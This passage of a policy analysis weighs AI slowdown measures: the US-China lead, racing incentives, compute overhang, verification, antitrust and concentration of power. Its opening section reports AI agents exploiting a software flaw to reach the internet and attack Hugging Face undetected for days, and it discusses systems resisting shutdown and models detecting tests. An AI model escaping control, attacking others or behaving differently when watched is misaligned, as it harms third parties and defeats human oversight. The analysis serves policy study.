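People can lose control gradually by handing decisions to AI until they can no longer manage without it. Resilience helps with this, and Bernardi and colleagues include loss of control to AI decision-makers among their examples. A hospital whose staff regularly practise working without the agent, for instance, can take its decisions back.

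Repairing software flaws helps less if a model breaks out, because a stronger model can find flaws that nobody knew about. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. Repairs still help, because they stop every attacker, human or machine, from using the flaws they fix. OpenAI's agents, for example, used a software flaw to reach the internet before they attacked Hugging Face.

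Limiting the harm from a break-out also requires someone to notice it. OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had got into Hugging Face. Anthropic's policy framework contains fairly detailed resilience plans for biology and hacking, but the company admits that its plans for loss of control are far less developed. They amount to a general aim of being able to detect and shut down an AI system that has escaped control.

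Remedies such as restoring records, paying damages and passing a better law work only if people still control the computers and institutions needed to carry them out. A highly capable system that resisted shutdown could take away that control. Good backups and a solvent developer are therefore reasons to let the hospital agent go on sale sooner, but poor reasons to let a company build a self-improving system sooner.

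## Checking whether rivals, stored-up progress or weak enforcement undo the measure

A government that has chosen a measure needs to know what could make it fail, or even make people less safe than they would be without it, and how officials would notice in time to change course.

### The American lead over China

According to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that the country cannot have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China. President Trump made a similar argument, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). The Washington Free Beacon calls a pause unilateral disarmament.

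This objection depends on Chinese developers keeping their present speed if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, examined this assumption in 2026 and estimated that Chinese developers were about 6 to 7 months behind, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. It calls this close following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American models (distillation), copy efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and buy training data after its price has fallen.

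The larger figure comes mostly from compute. The Institute for Progress estimated that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, about half of which the Chinese companies can close through distillation.

A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for about 3.25 months of the American lead. The table gives the estimated lead that would eventually remain, at that rate, if American companies put less compute into stronger models and Chinese companies changed nothing.

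| American compute for stronger models | Advantage over China | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting wins back half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| A tenth | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

Halving the compute would shorten the actual lead by less than two months, but the AI Futures Project's compute shares would require at least the tenfold cut in the last row. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. Its own numbers only narrowly support that conclusion for the strictest proposals.

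Delaying releases affects the lead differently because it limits what Chinese developers can copy. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. The gap between the best public American and Chinese models might not change much, but China could fall further behind the models that American companies use internally.

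However, ChinaTalk points out that this isn't pacing, because capabilities would grow inside the companies as fast as before. Hospitals and banks would get more time to prepare for each model, but safety researchers would get no more time before the next one exists. OpenAI had not yet released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. So this option does the least to reduce the risk of loss of control, although it best protects the American lead.

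Some of these numbers are uncertain. The seven-month gap is measured from public release, so ChinaTalk's author would add about two months for models that American companies hold back. Other estimates are lower. Mint's *America versus China* cites a Mozilla report that put the gap between the top proprietary American models and the best freely downloadable ones, many of them Chinese, at 4.4 months. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* describes the two countries' models as nearing parity. There is also little evidence on how much distillation helps.

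Distillation may be getting harder, too. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the defences hold, the lead should grow even without delayed releases. But they work largely by hiding a model's reasoning, and customers who use an AI agent to write software still see each action it takes. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges in a campaign aimed at software engineering and long tasks. AI systems need the same skills to build their successors, so China may be closest behind in the most dangerous capabilities.

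The estimate depends heavily on chips. If Chinese companies doubled their compute, the lead without drafting would shrink by another 3.25 months. Anthropic uses two scenarios for 2028 to argue that a commanding lead requires tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both, but ChinaTalk's numbers support the same conclusion.

Lighter rules, such as testing and reporting requirements, hardly affect America's lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that testing a model for dangerous abilities costs very little compared with training it. Competition with China is therefore a serious argument against deep slowdowns but a weak one against these lighter rules.

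The clearest sign of trouble would be a Chinese model that beats every public American one. Its developer could not have reached that level by copying unless it had stolen an unreleased model. A narrowing gap is harder to interpret, because American companies may be holding models back. Evaluators working inside those companies could tell whether they are.

### Whether racing is in either country's interest

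Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the best people in every kind of mental work. In their illustration, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

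Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because it understates the danger to the winner. A hurried developer may lose control of its own system, and a rival that fears domination may start a war to prevent it. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else.

Carlsmith shows with an example how much this changes. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to superintelligence alone, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. Getting there first lowers the risk by 10 points if the rival is rushing, but raises it by 40 points if the rival is holding back. Each country may then do best by doing what it expects the other to do, which game theorists call a stag hunt. An agreement is easier to keep in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side gains by breaking it while the other complies.

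Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. Carlsmith adds that a government which doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless. Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

China may also distrust the offer. Experts Qi interviewed for the state-run Global Times see American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. Their views are better evidence of the official line than of what the government would accept in negotiations. But Amodei does say that democracies must keep their lead while they slow down, which reassures politicians in Washington but gives those in Beijing a reason not to take part.

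### Progress that builds up during a slowdown

A halt on training doesn't by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from having ideas. Both can build up into an overhang, a stock of unused compute and methods that companies use all at once when the halt ends.

Suppose compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's example. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. After a one-year halt, companies would have 4 times as much compute, and each chip would achieve about 2.8 times as much:

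4 × 2.8 ≈ 11.

The first training run after the halt could therefore be worth 11 times as much as the last one before it. Without the halt, companies would have made the same progress in several steps, and people could have learned from each.

This is close to a worst case. Researchers improve algorithms partly by running experiments on large numbers of chips, so a halt that covered those experiments would also slow algorithmic progress. Governments could also halt the production of new chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes such a moratorium and cites a forecast that AI compute would otherwise grow tenfold in two years.

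A jump also does less harm if researchers finish the safeguard during the halt. Otherwise, Gan's case for an early pause holds only if a jump is not disproportionately dangerous.

Governments can avoid the jump by releasing the limits gradually, through the green-lighting that Carlsmith describes. He thinks the idea of a single pause, after which the race resumes unchanged, misleads people. Suppose a regulator lets the effective size of training runs double every two months, with tests in between. If chips and ideas kept accumulating at their normal rate, companies would take about 17 months to use up the overhang, compared with seven if it stopped growing. The one-year halt would then affect development for almost two and a half years, and a government should say so at the start.

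Better algorithms also help evaders. If the leader stops, a developer with a tenth of its compute could match it in a little over two years at the eight-month rate, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half years. Estimates of the time it takes to halve the compute needed range from 5 to 14 months, so the developer with a tenth could take from 17 months to almost four years.

A compute limit therefore has to fall over time to remain equally strict. MIRI proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². At the same rate, the ban's threshold would have to fall to the current monitoring threshold after about four and a half years. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he doubts a halt could last for decades.

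To check whether its compute limits are still tight enough, a regulator could have a laboratory rebuild an old model every few months with as little compute as possible. If the compute needed falls faster than the regulator assumed, the limits have become too loose.

### Verification methods that are themselves unfinished

Limits also need enforcement. Barnett and colleagues, all from MIRI, graded the technological readiness of 35 methods that governments could use to halt dangerous AI activities.

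| Readiness | Meaning | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No technological hurdles | 15 | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, protecting whistleblowers |
| Medium | Real-world use needs significant effort | 12 | Securing model weights, defining capability thresholds, banning certain research |
| Low | Not even a working prototype | 8 | Chips that report their location or restrict their own use, AI auditors, models that nobody can retrain |

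All five plans for a halt that Barnett and colleagues examined need substantial control over compute, and most rely on methods with a low grade. An interim measure can therefore itself depend on an immature method. A treaty that relies on chips that report their location cannot work until engineers have built those chips, and by then companies may have built the AI systems the treaty was supposed to delay.

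The grades are preliminary and reflect only technological hurdles. Outside evaluation of models has a high grade because anyone with access can run the tests, but models in 2026 often detected that they were being tested. Tracking the whereabouts of key researchers also has a high grade, although many people would find it unacceptable.

A government can start at home with measures that rely mainly on people, such as inspectors in data centres and auditors in companies. Between rivals, a moratorium on new chips is probably the easiest measure to verify, because the few dozen advanced chip factories are large, expensive and fragile. But it leaves existing chips in use, so governments would have to adopt it before companies have enough chips to build dangerous systems.

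Secret research is much harder to find than a secret data centre. Carlsmith compares the problem to the ban on biological weapons, which lacked effective verification. The Soviet Union violated that ban for years with a huge secret programme. He thinks the surveillance needed to rule out hidden AI research would quickly become "extremely scary in itself".

Inspectors should suspect evasion if chips are missing from an inventory or if a company's models improve more than its declared compute can explain.

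### Telling safety research from capability research

An exemption for safety research gives companies a reason to mislabel other work, and even an honest company would have trouble separating the two. Suppose the developer of the hospital agent trains it to notice when it is unsure and ask a technician. The agent becomes safer, but it can also handle longer tasks without going wrong, which is what customers pay for. An inspector would see the same code, chips and staff whatever the company's purpose.

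Safety researchers may also need the newest models, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this need among the arguments for racing. It makes an exemption for safety research hard to police, because any model that helps one team find flaws in the agent can also help another team build a stronger agent.

Shares of compute are easier to check than purposes, but a company might not voluntarily keep to a set share. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke a commitment to use 20% of its secured compute for a team working on aligning superintelligence.

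Regulators can avoid part of the problem by watching results. If a company's models keep gaining general abilities although its recorded capability research has almost stopped, the exemption is too wide, and regulators can narrow it without proving that anyone lied.

### Antitrust limits on agreements to slow down

Companies that agree to slow down together, without waiting for a law, risk violating the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts condemn agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output, whatever the justification. They judge many other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. An agreement to slow capability development could fall into the first group. Companies face much less antitrust risk if they fund safety research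 jointly and each decides its own timetable.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses four ways for companies to pause when a model fails a safety test:

- Each company decides independently, under public pressure. This raises little antitrust concern because there is no agreement.
- The companies sign a contract to pause. This carries considerable risk.
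- Each company signs with the same outside auditor and promises to pause if any company's model fails. This is still risky, but the auditor's independence might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they cite the employees' letter in July and the executives' public replies to Amodei's September essay. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public praise for a rival's essay may not be enough.

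Lawyers disagree about how courts should treat agreements among AI companies to slow down. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe promote competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about a slowdown instead of joint safety protocols.

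A good reason not to exempt safety agreements from competition law altogether is that rivals who are allowed to coordinate on safety can also use the opportunity to keep it low. European carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust technology, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about $1 billion.

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects joint research from antitrust liability. Courts judge the research under the rule of reason, and participants can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. Felstead thinks the act may not cover development pauses because it excludes restrictions on output. He would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger and result from a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. He also supports an exemption for sharing information about risks, modelled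 on a 2015 cybersecurity law.

The antitrust agencies could act without Congress by issuing new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew the old ones in December 2024, which ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) calls a costly error. But guidelines cannot stop private lawsuits like the one from September.

According to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), the companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. A law requiring the slowdown would be better than an exemption permitting it, because legislators would decide what the companies have to do. Until such a law exists, companies can still accept outside evaluators without any agreement among themselves. Regulators should become suspicious if a safety agreement begins to cover prices, customers or release dates unrelated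 to the stated danger.

### Who gains control

A measure can reduce the danger from AI and still give a few companies or governments too much power. Mint reports that analysts at PitchBook, a financial data company, argue that outside audits and slower development could keep out start-ups that cannot afford to comply. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes a similar point about the September White House accord, whose signatories already had the controls they agreed to. If Congress turned the accord into law, smaller developers would have to build those controls from scratch. Thresholds like those in Anthropic's framework would exempt small companies, but not a new company that grows past the thresholds.

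Carlsmith worries more about governments than about start-ups. A national regulator can approve AI models without owning any, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them, but there is no comparable neutral body to oversee countries. Governments might therefore merge AI development into one international project, or let one country enforce the limits through overwhelming military power. Whoever controlled the project or the military could dominate everyone else.

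Development without limits can concentrate power too, if one company or country gets far enough ahead. A slowdown could give people time to set up checks on such power before they need them. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring them to be transparent, and setting end dates for their powers. End dates don't work well for a long halt, so a long halt would depend more on the other protections.

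Power is becoming too concentrated when the body that approves new models starts developing its own, or when a government exempts its own AI projects from the limits it enforces on others.
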